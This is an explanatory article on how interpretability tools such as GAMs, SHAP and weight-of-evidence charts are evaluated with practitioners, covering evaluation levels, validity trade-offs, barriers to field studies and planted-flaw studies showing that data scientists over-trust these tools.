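# How interpretability tools are evaluated: controlled studies and use in practitioners' own work

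## Interpretability tools and the settings in which they are tested

An interpretability tool is software that shows a person information about how a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Most of these tools are for practitioners, the people who build, test or maintain models as part of their job. Training a model produces rules that nobody wrote down, and a model can score well on a test while relying on a bad rule, so practitioners need a way to inspect what the model has learned. The field that builds these tools is called interpretable machine learning or explainable AI (XAI), and many authors use the two terms interchangeably. It has produced many tools but much less evidence about whether they help anyone. To collect that evidence, researchers either give practitioners a ready-made model and dataset or watch them use the tool on their own models.

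### An example: predicting income

A standard exercise in the field is to train a model on a table of census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The version in *InstaSHAP* (2025), a paper on explanation methods, has thirteen features (columns such as age, education and weekly working hours). Five simple models of a kind described below averaged 84.2% accuracy on this version.

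The practitioner can't tell from that figure how the model uses age, so she opens a tool that plots predicted income against age. The curve climbs from the twenties to about fifty, as she expected, but it also has a sharp spike at age zero. In the raw records, she finds that one office typed 0 when it didn't know a person's age, and that most of its forms came from a wealthy district. She corrects the records and retrains the model. The spike is invented, but the tools are meant for this kind of work. The example also includes most of what a study could measure: whether she noticed the spike, whether she read it correctly, what she did next, and whether she would have found the fault anyway by sorting the age column.

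She could have got her curve by choosing a model that people can read directly. *InterpretML* (2019), the paper that introduced an open-source package of these methods, calls such models "glassbox"; other authors say white-box. The example that matters most here is the generalized additive model, or GAM. A GAM has a separate curve for each feature, called a shape function, and adds up the readings:

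log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours) + …

Here p is the predicted probability that the person earns more than $50,000, and b is a constant. Say b is −1.2 and, for one person, age contributes +0.6, education +0.7, hours +0.4 and everything else −0.1. The total is 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 60%. In a GAM of this basic form there is nothing else to find. The curves are the model, and a practitioner who has looked at all thirteen has seen everything it can do. (Thirteen hundred curves would be another matter, however glassy the box.)

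The alternative is to keep a model that nobody can read, such as a neural network, and compute an explanation of it afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2023) describes SHAP as one of the two most common methods for data in tables. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for a given person and its average output.

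To keep the arithmetic small, take a model with two features. Its average output is a 24% chance of high income, and for one person it outputs 60%. If the software fixes only this person's age and fills in education from other people's records, the output averages 34%. If it fixes only education, the output averages 40%. Reveal age and then education, and age gets 10 points and education 26. Reveal them in the other order, and education gets 16 and age 20. SHAP averages over the orders, so age scores 15 and education 21, which together make up the 36-point gap. For n features the score of feature i is

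φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, v(S) is the average output when the software fixes only the features in S, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i. With thirteen features there are 8,192 sets to evaluate, so software usually takes shortcuts.

These scores describe only the model. A score of 21 points for education means that this person's education raised the model's output, but it does not mean that a degree would raise anyone's pay. *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods* lists among SHAP's limits that it cannot be used to infer causes and that it has trouble with features that depend on one another, as education and occupation do.

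SHAP's basic output is a local explanation, while a GAM's curves are a global one. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe local interpretability as knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as why a bank rejected a loan application, and global interpretability as knowing the general patterns. A GAM provides both, since anyone can read one person's values off the curves. SHAP needs an extra step to provide a global view. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *Summarize with Caution*, point out that many common tools create a global view by averaging the absolute size of each feature's local scores, a use the local methods were never designed for. Averaging discards the direction of each effect and hides rare effects. If one record in five hundred has an age of zero, even a huge score on that record hardly changes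 the average, so the practitioner in the example may never see her spike.

Studying language models requires different tools because their inputs are text and researchers are interested in the activations, the numbers a model computes between input and output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those activations to test whether particular information, such as whether a statement is true, can be recovered from them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. People or another language model then label each feature, typically by summarising the texts that activate it most.

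Much of the research has moved to tools of this kind. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) classified 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concept-based explanations, the class that includes sparse autoencoders, made up 31%. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal computation, made up 19%, and feature attribution, the class that includes SHAP, made up 18%. But Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *PatchLens* that almost everything researchers know about how users read interpretability output comes from outside mechanistic work, mostly from methods that score the importance of inputs. Results about SHAP may well not carry over, because reading a bar chart of thirteen named columns is very different from reading a dictionary of thousands of machine-labelled features.

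### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a system interpretable to the extent that it can be explained to a person in terms that person understands. Under this definition, interpretability is something to test on people. Their classification of the tests is still standard.

In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of doctors making diagnoses. In the income case, practitioners would search a model for errors, some with the tool and some without, and the researchers would count the errors each group found. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept a shortened or partial version of the task as long as domain experts do it. They also ask for a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help others do the same task.

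Human-grounded evaluation still involves people but simplifies the task. The participants are often laypeople, who are cheaper and easier to find than experts. A participant might see the age curve and a person's details and guess the model's output (forward simulation), say what would have to change for the output to flip (counterfactual simulation), or pick the better of two explanations. Many later authors call such a simplified exercise a proxy task, but Doshi-Velez and Kim use that term for their remaining level, which involves no people.

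That level is functionally grounded evaluation, in which a formula stands in for human judgement. A researcher might count the features in an explanation, on the theory that fewer are easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure being used, though they also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. This validation is often missing. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) draws on eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and describes practice as heavily skewed toward functionally grounded evaluation. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize metrics as mathematically precise but practically meaningless when nobody has checked that a better score means a better-informed user.

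### Four choices inside "lab or field"

The three levels sort studies by who takes part and what they do, but not by whose model is used. That matters a lot when the user is a practitioner, because someone who built a model knows things about it that a newcomer can't. The usual division into lab and field studies does cover whose model it is, but combines this with other differences. A study involves four separate choices: who the user is, whose model it is, whether the task is real, and whether anyone knows the right answer. A typical lab study uses the researchers' model, a set task and an answer key (a list of correct answers fixed in advance). In a typical field study, practitioners work on their own models without an answer key. Many studies fit neither description.

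Lincroft and colleagues ran two studies that show that the users, model and task can be chosen independently. Their tool, PatchLens, lets people without a machine-learning background inspect and alter a language model's activations in a web browser. In the main study, 61 non-experts used either PatchLens or a rival teaching tool and then took a multiple-choice test. The participants were the tool's intended users, but the researchers supplied the model and scored the test with an answer key. The test detected no difference in knowledge between the groups. However, participants could also type in their own prompts, and 21 of the 32 PatchLens users did so, compared with 1 of the 29 who used the rival tool. This was a large difference in behaviour that an answer key could not have scored.

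Before building the tool, the same team held a workshop where thirteen philosophy graduate students tried one of its techniques on a supplied language model and then explored questions of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of potentially interesting behaviour. It is hard to tell whether these signs were real, because there were no known answers to check them against, and one participant said they were unsure how to draw firm conclusions from them.

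*XALIGN* (2026) evaluates a tool for explaining weather-related predictions with three experts in explainable AI, meteorology or both, who are about as suitable as participants could be. It is not a field study, however, because the experts completed structured exercises after a walkthrough of the tool. Longer case studies with domain experts remain future work.

A study of practitioners can be miscited as a study of their own work if readers confuse who took part with whose data and model they used. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed eleven data scientists using a GAM package or SHAP, and surveyed 197 more. Lincroft and colleagues cite this as evidence about practitioners using tools "in their own workflows", but the participants used data and a model that Kaur and colleagues had prepared for them. The study is good evidence of how data scientists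 use these tools on an unfamiliar model, but only indirect evidence of how they would use them on a model they had worked with for a year.

### Validity, and why no study has all of it

How a tool is tested affects three kinds of validity. Internal validity is how confident we can be that the tool caused a measured difference. It is poor if, for example, practitioners with the tool find more errors than those without it, but the tool went to the more experienced team. Ecological validity is how closely the test conditions match ordinary work, including deadlines, messy data and colleagues who know why a column is in the dataset. External validity is how far a finding holds for other people, models, tasks and workplaces.

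Ecological validity and generalisability are easy to confuse, but a study can have one without the other. A six-month study of one bank's fraud team working with its own models would have excellent ecological validity, but its findings might not hold for any other team. An artificial experiment could generalise better if it measured a common habit in how people read a curve.

Researchers who study behaviour want precise control and measurement, a realistic setting, and results that generalise across people. The social psychologist Joseph McGrath argued in *Dilemmatics* (1981), and again in 1989, that no study can maximise all three, because the steps that improve one weaken another. A laboratory experiment gains precision by simplifying the setting, which makes it less realistic. A field study keeps the natural setting but gives up control over what happens in it. A sample survey reaches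 many people but asks them about situations they are not in at the time.

More money does not remove the difficulty. To compare thirty practitioners who have a tool with thirty who lack it, researchers want all sixty to examine the same model, and at most a few of them can have built it. Researchers can combine methods with different weaknesses, as Kaur and colleagues did when they closely observed eleven people and then surveyed 197, although neither part used participants' own models. McGrath's argument does not excuse weak studies either. It rules out doing perfectly on all three counts, but a test with a few students, an artificial question and no comparison group does badly on all of them, which the dilemma does not require.

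### How often researchers test tools on people

Papers on explainable AI do not often report testing on people, though the most quoted figure for how many do is probably too low. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested testing on people. The team read those 253 and found that 128 reported a human evaluation, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

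The search string is the weak point. It matches words like "user" or "human" just before words like "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", but not "study". A paper whose abstract reports "a user study with 40 participants", and uses none of the other phrases, would count as having no human evaluation. Suh and colleagues concede that their criteria may be inaccurate but argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%.

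Reviews that examined the papers themselves found more user studies. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major AI conferences between 2014 and 2020. It found user studies in 22% of them, a share that stayed roughly flat over the period, while 33% offered only anecdotal examples. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of their later set. The lower figure may not reflect a decline, because the two sets cover different venues and kinds of paper, and Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify the papers (it agreed with their own answers on 88% of 25 spot checks). In computer security, *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found a share of 14%. A fair estimate for the main machine-learning conferences is between a tenth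 and a fifth. Neither the Nauta nor the Moshkovitz count includes human-computer interaction venues, where Moshkovitz and colleagues say such studies are more common and where Kaur and colleagues published theirs.

The usual explanation for not testing interpretability methods with people is that such experiments take time, money and ethics approval, which is reasonable up to a point. Nauta and colleagues also relay an argument from other researchers that small changes in a method's settings can generate thousands of different explanations, far more than anyone could show to participants. These reasons justify screening early versions automatically, but they are a poor reason to skip testing with people when a finished method is promoted as easy for people to understand.

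The human tests also vary in quality. Among the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, many recruited college students in place of the intended users, and many asked little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable. Only 23% of the user studies that Nauta and colleagues found involved domain experts in a real application, which is about 16 of the 312 papers they reviewed, or 5%. These may include few practitioners, since a domain expert is typically a doctor or lawyer who receives a model's output, not the engineer who has to fix the model. None of these reviews reports whose model the participants were looking at, so we can't tell from them how many tools have been tested on a practitioner's own model.

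## Why researchers give practitioners a ready-made model

Practitioners use interpretability tools on their own models, but Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) gave ten practitioners a supplied model to test a tool the researchers had built. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* lists three obstacles to using the participants' own models: getting access to the data, the different types of data they worked with, and the difficulty of finding patterns across such different settings.

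The paper gives these reasons in one sentence, without examples. Other researchers have described the access problem in detail, though, and the problem with data types follows from how the tool calculates its explanations.

### How the tool works

The tool calculates the weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. The idea goes back to Charles Peirce in 1878, and I. J. Good popularised it from 1950 onwards. Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, had already tried it on two simple applications. For evidence e, a hypothesis h and an alternative h′, the definition is

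woe(h/h′ : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | h′) ],

where P(e | h) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the logarithm is the natural one.

The 2021 paper uses the example of a doctor who wants to know whether a patient has the flu. The evidence is a fever, h is "flu" and h′ is "no flu". If people with the flu are twice as likely to have a fever as people without it, the weight of evidence is log 2, or about 0.69. Bayes' rule connects this number to what the doctor wants to know:

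log [ P(h | e) / P(h′ | e) ] = log [ P(h) / P(h′) ] + woe(h/h′ : e).

The left side is the log of the odds of flu once the doctor knows about the fever. The first term on the right is the log of the odds beforehand, or the prior log-odds. Adding log 2 to a logarithm doubles the number inside it, so the fever doubles the odds of flu.

If one patient has the flu for every ten who don't, the fever moves the odds from 1:10 to 2:10 and the probability of flu from 9% to 17%. In an epidemic where half of all patients have the flu, the same fever moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 and the probability from 50% to 67%. The weight of evidence is 0.69 both times, so the doctor also needs to know the prior to judge whether this patient probably has the flu.

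People often neglect the prior when they judge probabilities, which psychologists call the base rate fallacy. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues object that many interpretability methods don't show the prior, and that even those that do mainly explain the final probability, which combines the prior and the evidence. Their tool shows the two separately. In the study materials, for instance, the model puts one news article in the "world" section with a probability of 99%. About a quarter of the articles are world news, so the prior log-odds are −1.09, or odds of roughly 1 to 3. The article's features add 5.69, which brings the total to 4.60, or odds of about 99 to 1.

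The total is a sum over features, and the tool can draw one bar for each feature or group of related features, such as all those related to length. When there are many classes, it can also explain a prediction in steps. A doctor learns little from the evidence for flu against a hundred thousand other diseases, so the tool would first weigh viral diseases against bacterial ones and then flu against the other viral diseases. The paper calls this a sequential explanation, as opposed to a one-shot explanation, which compares the predicted class with all the others at once.

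Another article in the study materials received a 75% prediction of "business". The tool first compared business, social media and world news with entertainment, lifestyle and technology (a weight of 1.96). It then compared business and social media with world news (a weight of 3.74), which left only business and social media to compare.

### What ten practitioners did with it

The supplied model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It predicted which of six sections of the website Mashable an article appeared in, using features such as the article's length, its links and how positive its language was. It classified 82.9% of the test articles correctly. The paper describes a dataset of 39,797 articles with 59 features, but the participants' notebook lists 33,510 articles and 53 features. The number of missing features matches the number of sections,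 so the researchers may have removed columns that gave the answer away.

The researchers chose this dataset because people can understand it without expert knowledge. It also has enough classes to make sequential explanations worthwhile and enough features to make grouping worthwhile. A participant's own model might have had two classes and eight features, too few for either option to help much.

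Forty-one people answered a recruitment survey, and the researchers picked ten of them at random. All ten were practitioners, with between one and twenty years of experience. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated the role of machine learning in their jobs at 6.7 on average, but their experience with interpretability tools at 3.2 and their familiarity with the weight of evidence at 0.9. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, they answered questions about the model, thinking aloud as they worked. The study took 1.7 hours on average, and each participant received a $40 gift card.

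For some questions, participants had to identify which aspects of an article had contributed most to a prediction, or how to change the article to make the model more confident. For others, they had to explain why the model had not predicted certain classes, which they could do precisely only with a sequential explanation. Two of the researchers had written an answer key in advance.

Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities. The section on priors took up a third of their tutorial time on average, and most participants either ignored the priors or used them incorrectly. Ignoring them is harmless when all classes are equally common. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), which applies the weight of evidence to decision support, gives the rule of choosing the hypothesis with the highest total weight, but the rule holds only under that condition. The classes in the news data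 were not equally common, as business articles outnumbered lifestyle articles by about three to one.

Even so, the participants correctly answered the main study questions where priors were relevant. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that they may have used the priors indirectly, through the class probabilities on the screen. Kaur and colleagues had similarly found that data scientists considered GAMs and SHAP useful but couldn't explain the concepts behind them.

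Seven of the ten also answered the sequential questions accurately. Two participants gave wrong answers in the main study because they confused a negative weight of evidence with a negative feature value. The tutorial may not have helped participants interpret the numbers. It gives log 2 as about 0.30, the base-10 value, but its table for judging the strength of evidence uses natural logarithms, in which log 2 is 0.69.

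People who spent longer on the tutorial tended to give better answers. The researchers take this as a sign that good tutorials matter, which is plausible, but careful people may both read tutorials more slowly and give better answers. Ten participants are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

An answer counted as correct if it picked out, for example, a feature with a large positive weight. The score therefore measures whether participants read the tool's charts correctly, not whether the charts were accurate about the random forest. The study also had no group without the tool, so it can't show how much the tool helped.

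The interviews afterwards came closest to showing whether participants would use the tool at work. Several could imagine showing the charts to customers, and one who worked with medical data called the tool a "must-have" for that purpose. But not everyone expected to use it in their own work, and very experienced participants already had ways of checking that a model's predictions were reasonable. Participants were guessing at their future behavior after less than two hours with the tool, and nobody checked what they did later.

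### Getting access to the data

If the researchers had watched the participant with the medical data use the tool on his own model, they would have seen confidential records. The tool explains one prediction at a time, so each chart would have shown details of one patient.

*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) tested explanation methods on clinical prediction models. Because of privacy and security concerns and an ethics committee's requirements, the researchers could not share their datasets with anyone outside the research protocol the committee had approved. An outside team that wanted to watch them work would presumably have had to join the protocol first.

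The employer also has to agree, which is a problem even for researchers who only want to talk to practitioners. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) sought interviews with people who measure whether language-model systems portray social groups in harmful ways. Many people in relevant roles declined because of non-disclosure agreements or other confidentiality concerns. Twelve agreed to an interview, and some of them refused to answer certain questions to avoid breaking their non-disclosure agreements.

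Other interviewers also had trouble recruiting practitioners. For *Going public* (2023), a study of public participation in commercial AI labs, researchers sent 47 personal invitations and two broadcast messages, but still described their sample as relatively small. They thought the risk of revealing commercially sensitive information or corporate malpractice had made people less willing to take part. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), 25 practitioners filled in a screening form, 18 met the criteria and 12 took part. Some people may have dropped out for ordinary reasons, such as being busy. But these were interview studies, and a company that worries about what employees might say in an interview will probably worry more about letting a researcher watch their screens.

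The most detailed account of working inside a company comes from a neighbouring field. *Information Visualization Evaluation in Large Companies* (Sedlmair, Isenberg and colleagues, 2011) describes three and a half years at the carmaker BMW, where the researchers built and tested nine visualization tools for engineers who analyse in-car communication networks. Most of the obstacles came from the company's rules and working habits, which would affect interpretability tools in much the same way.

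One such obstacle was that large companies often require approval before employees can use a new program, which Sedlmair and colleagues warn can become a long and exhausting process. Another was time, since they found it much easier to recruit engineers for an hour or less than for longer sessions. The weight-of-evidence study lasted 40 minutes longer than that, and its tutorial took roughly 40 minutes.

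Ethics review adds further delay. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues needed approval from their institution's review board even though their participants only looked at public news articles. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of why experts in AI safety and ethics don't do more research with human participants, one interviewee said that waiting for approval can interrupt a project. Using a practitioner's own data can also mean having to protect the patients or customers in the records.

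Even when researchers can observe practitioners at work, they may not be able to record what happens. Because of confidentiality rules at BMW, Sedlmair and colleagues studied one tool without audio or video. They sent two or three observers instead of one, and the observers took notes and wrote a summary immediately afterwards. Such rules can also prevent researchers from sharing their material with a second coder, who independently classifies the same observations as a check on the first. These restrictions would seriously weaken a study like the one on the weight of evidence, which relied on transcripts of people thinking aloud. A note-taker might write down that a participant got an answer wrong but miss the remark that revealed why, for example that the participant had confused a negative weight with a negative value.

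Finally, companies often restrict what researchers can publish about internal work, particularly if it gives the company a competitive advantage. Sedlmair and colleagues had to blur the labels in a screenshot of one of their tools. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* omits participants' demographics and describes their companies and roles only in general terms, to avoid identifying anyone. Leaving out such details makes it harder for readers to judge whether the findings apply to their own workplace.

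Researchers can overcome these obstacles, but it takes a lot of work. At BMW, five leading analysts used a tool called AutobahnVis 2.0 for eight weeks on their own data and problems. The researchers first had to convince managers with results from an earlier study, then build the tool into the company's existing analysis software. They spent more time dealing with technical restrictions than designing and programming the visualizations, and they dropped a three-dimensional view of the car because the company's software didn't support the necessary data.

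Access may not be the main reason such studies are rare. Respondents in *Studying People to Study AI* ranked lack of time as the biggest barrier to human research, followed by funding and then access to participants. The ranking covers human research in general, and access would probably rank higher for research that involves watching people use their employer's models.

### Why different types of data are a technical problem

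A group of ten practitioners might include one who works with tables of bank customers, one with X-rays and one with customer emails. Fitting a tool to each person's data involves some clerical work, such as converting files. Even at a single company, Sedlmair and colleagues found so many file formats in use that they couldn't connect the first version of AutobahnVis directly to the engineers' software. They settled on a standard export format and translated some of the data by hand. Engineers later told them that they didn't use the tool because of the extra conversion. Researchers who ended a field study there could easily have concluded that the tool was bad when the problem was the file formats.

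The weight of evidence poses a deeper difficulty because its formula needs P(e | h), the probability of the evidence given the class, whereas most classifiers calculate the probability of the class given the evidence. A random forest can give a 75% probability that an article is a business article, but it can't give the proportion of business articles that are 700 words long. The tool has to estimate that proportion separately.

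It does so by running the model on many examples, sorting them by the model's predictions (not by their true classes), and fitting a second statistical model to each pile. In the study this second model was Gaussian naive Bayes, which fits a bell curve to each feature in each class. Say that articles the model labels "business" average 600 words, that the others average 400, and that both have a standard deviation of 200. For an article of 700 words, the weight of evidence from length is

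woe = [ (700 − 400)² − (700 − 600)² ] / (2 × 200²) = 1.

An article of this length is therefore e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely under "business" as under the alternative. (If the two standard deviations differ, the formula has an extra term.)

Naive Bayes is called naive because it assumes that features are independent within each class. For example, a fever and a high thermometer reading are the same evidence, but naive Bayes would count them separately. If that evidence should double the odds of flu, naive Bayes would quadruple them.

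Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested their estimates and found that accuracy improved with more samples and fell gradually as the number of features rose. But they ran this test on artificial data with a Gaussian naive Bayes model, so that they had true values for comparison and the estimator's assumptions were correct. They warn that the results may look different for other models. The user study used a random forest, which doesn't calculate these probabilities internally, so there were no true values to check the charts against.

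Bell curves are a reasonable start for a table of numbers, but they don't work for an X-ray, where a single pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours. The paper suggests other estimators for other data, such as recurrent neural networks for text and measurements over time, and more elaborate neural networks for images. Someone would have to program, train and check each one before the participant could open the tool. For this reason, the researchers in 2021 considered their method to be of limited use for images.

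Adapting a method to even one new data type can take a lot of work. In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) later adapted the weight of evidence to photographs of skin lesions. They added a layer that turns each image into scores for a few visual concepts, then calculated the weight of evidence from those scores rather than trying to estimate probabilities for pixels.

One version of the researchers' tool finds concepts by itself but labels them only with numbers, such as "Feature 3". The other uses twelve named concepts, such as "Regular Pigmentation". The researchers had to train it to recognize these using a second set of skin images labelled with those concepts. A practitioner working with chest X-rays would need different concepts and images labelled with them.

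The adaptation also changed the model. Le and colleagues replaced its final layer, which makes the classification, with one based on the weight of evidence. For one of the three image-recognition networks they tried, the new versions scored about as well as the original on a standard measure of accuracy (80.6 and 79.5, against 80.3). For the other two, they scored between one and four points lower. Such a change may be acceptable in a new product, but in a field study the participant would no longer be looking at the model she uses at work.

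Inconsistent data is a better reason to supply a model in the weight-of-evidence study than it would be in a study of SHAP on tables. SHAP needs only the model's outputs when some feature values are replaced with values from other records, so it doesn't require a new probability model for every dataset. For images or emails, someone still has to decide what counts as a feature.

### Finding patterns, and the study the researchers wanted

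Even with full access and a suitable estimator for every participant, ten people with different models would answer different sets of questions. The finding that seven out of ten answered the sequential questions accurately makes sense only because all ten had the same questions about the same model. Staying within one company doesn't solve this, because teams at BMW with apparently similar tasks and data worked in very different ways. Sedlmair and colleagues warn that studying different teams can produce very different findings.

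Alvarez-Melis and colleagues list the small number of participants and the restriction to practitioners among the main limitations of their study. They also say they can't be sure that the experience resembled the participants' daily work, for instance with their own datasets. They would have preferred a longitudinal field study, in which several types of participants used the tool over time and gained expertise with it. They called this infeasible because it would have required additional resources, for example to support multiple types of data.

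The main negative result might have been different if participants had used their own models. They struggled with the priors of a news dataset they had never seen. Someone who has spent a year on a fraud model knows that fraud is rare, and may find priors much less abstract. But people might also keep ignoring the priors for months. The researchers recommend that future studies use participants' own models and ask questions that matter in their day-to-day work.

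## Controlled studies of practitioners working on a supplied model

A researcher who supplies the data and the model can decide in advance what is wrong with them and then count how many people notice. Harmanpreet Kaur, a human-computer interaction researcher, has worked with different colleagues on three studies that do this. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, her team put faults into the census data for both the observations and the survey. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) compared practitioners who had an interpretability tool with those who didn't. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared experts with novices.

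The 2020 team concluded that data scientists "over-trust and misuse" these tools, and the two later studies investigate why. The conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers.

### Turning problems from real work into planted flaws

The 2020 team interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company, for about 40 minutes each, about what goes wrong when they build and evaluate models. They identified six common problems from the transcripts, five of which concerned data. They added all six to the Adult Income data, the 1994 census records used in the income-prediction exercise. These were planted flaws, which are defects that researchers put into data or a model so that they know what there is to find.

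| Problem from the interviews | How the team built it in | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values that someone filled in badly | Changed age to 38, the average, for 10% of the people earning over $50,000 | 4 |
| Data that change over time | Asked whether the 1994 model would work on current data after adjusting for inflation | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Split one type of employer into "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | 1 |
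| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Cut weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 |
| Too few cases to debug from | Asked for ways to improve the model, based on explanations of 20 misclassified people | 8 |

Some rows are not strictly planted flaws. The original data already had two columns for education, and two of the problems were questions about a model that the team hadn't altered to create a flaw.

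The age flaw shows best how a small change to the data ends up in a chart. Filling gaps with the average is a common shortcut, and it does limited harm if the gaps are random. In this case only high earners had "gaps", so an age of 38 became a sign of a high income. Say that 240 people out of 1,000 are high earners, and that 25 of the 1,000 are really 38, including 8 high earners. About a third of the 38-year-olds are then high earners. Now change the age of 24 other high earners to 38. The records show 49 people aged 38, of whom 32 are high earners, or about two-thirds. A model trained on these records learns that 38 is an excellent age for a salary, and its predictions spike there. (The 10% is from the study, but the other numbers are invented.)

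### What eleven data scientists noticed

Each participant received a printed tutorial and a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines code, charts and text. The notebook contained the altered data, a trained model and one tool that the team had already set up. The team randomly assigned six participants to a GAM package and five to SHAP. Participants explored the notebook on their own and then answered ten questions, six of which targeted the six problems.

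The team scored the answers generously. Any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted as noticing a problem if it came in response to the question about that problem. Even so, participants noticed fewer than half of the problems. The paper reports an average of 2.5 per participant, but the counts in its table add up to 29, or 2.6 per participant, so one of the figures must be slightly off.

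The average also combines two very different results. Participants noticed the two problems posed as questions 18 out of a possible 22 times, but noticed the four faults in the data itself only 11 out of a possible 44 times. Being asked whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work is almost enough to make someone doubt it, without any chart. The data faults are much closer to what a tool is supposed to reveal, but even there a question directed participants to the right column, which is help they wouldn't have at work.

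Participants were nevertheless fairly confident. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 on average, and that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. One GAM user saw that age 38 had the strongest positive influence on income, admitted not knowing why, and decided it made sense. A SHAP user was more careful and compared averages in the data. The result agreed with SHAP, so this participant concluded "All's good!" and gave the highest possible confidence ratings.

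That check could not have worked, because it used the same altered records. The model had learned the spike from the data. The tools worked in the sense that they displayed the spike, but practitioners who noticed something odd did not ask where it came from. An evaluation that tested only whether the charts were faithful to the model would have missed this failure.

Several participants trusted the tools because the packages were public and popular, rather than because of what the charts showed. Two participants were skeptical. One complained that the GAM package drew charts without interpreting them, and another lost faith in SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its scores.

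The claim that participants over-trusted the tool therefore rests on the faults they missed, their high confidence and their remarks. The trust questionnaire adds little evidence. The average score was 3.7 before participants used the tool and 3.9 afterwards, near the middle of a seven-point scale, and eleven people are too few to detect a change of that size. Like the weight-of-evidence study, this study had no group working without a tool. Four of the eleven participants noticed the age flaw, but we don't know how many would have noticed it with a plain table of ages.

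The two tools also ran on different models, so the comparison was not fully controlled. The team would have preferred to explain the same GAM with both, but the SHAP package would have needed too much computing time. SHAP users instead received a LightGBM model, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The two models were almost equally accurate on test data (90.7% for the GAM and 90.4% for LightGBM), but they could still have relied on different features, in which case even perfect tools would draw different charts. The team acknowledges that it compared whole packages. Its results are useful to someone choosing between the packages, but they can't show that one kind of chart is easier to read than the other when both describe the same model.

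### Two meanings of "contextual inquiry"

The 2020 team calls the notebook sessions a contextual inquiry, but the term normally refers to studying people where they usually work. UXmatters' *Why Are Contextual Inquiries So Difficult* (2012) gives the Usability Professionals' Association's definition, in which researchers interview people and then observe and question them as they work in their own environments. *Contextual Inquiry* (1997) compares the method to an apprenticeship, in which a master craftsman talks about his work as he does it and the apprentice interrupts with questions. Researchers similarly go to the customer's workplace and watch.

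The 2020 sessions kept part of this. The researchers met participants in person, asked about their usual work and watched them use a tool, but supplied everything that participants worked on, including the task. Naqvi and colleagues also use the term for sessions they ran by video call in a supplied notebook. The name makes readers more likely to mistake such sessions for field studies.

### A survey with false explanations

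The survey used the same data, models and tools with many more people. The team recruited through mailing lists at a large technology company and through social media, and received 253 responses. They removed 56 that contained gibberish or the same text in every box, leaving 197 people, who took about 44 minutes on average. Respondents couldn't run code, so the team showed them the results of commands that participants in the notebook sessions had commonly run.

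Because the team controlled everything on the screen, it could also show participants false explanations. About half of them (97 of the 197) saw charts in which the team had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important and vice versa. The team wanted to know whether people respond to the content of an explanation or merely to having one. A company would be unlikely to allow such misleading charts for a model that its staff relied on.

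People did respond to the content. Those who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable (p far below 0.001). The team had planned five comparisons for each of eight outcomes and didn't correct for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of those 40 tests would come out significant by chance, but a result this strong is unlikely to be one of them.

Even so, the false charts made no detectable difference to how ready participants thought the model was for deployment. Across all groups, 18.3% rated its readiness low, 14.2% were neutral, and the remaining two-thirds or so considered it more or less ready. One participant read the false charts as a sensible story about a married, college-educated person with a full-time job.

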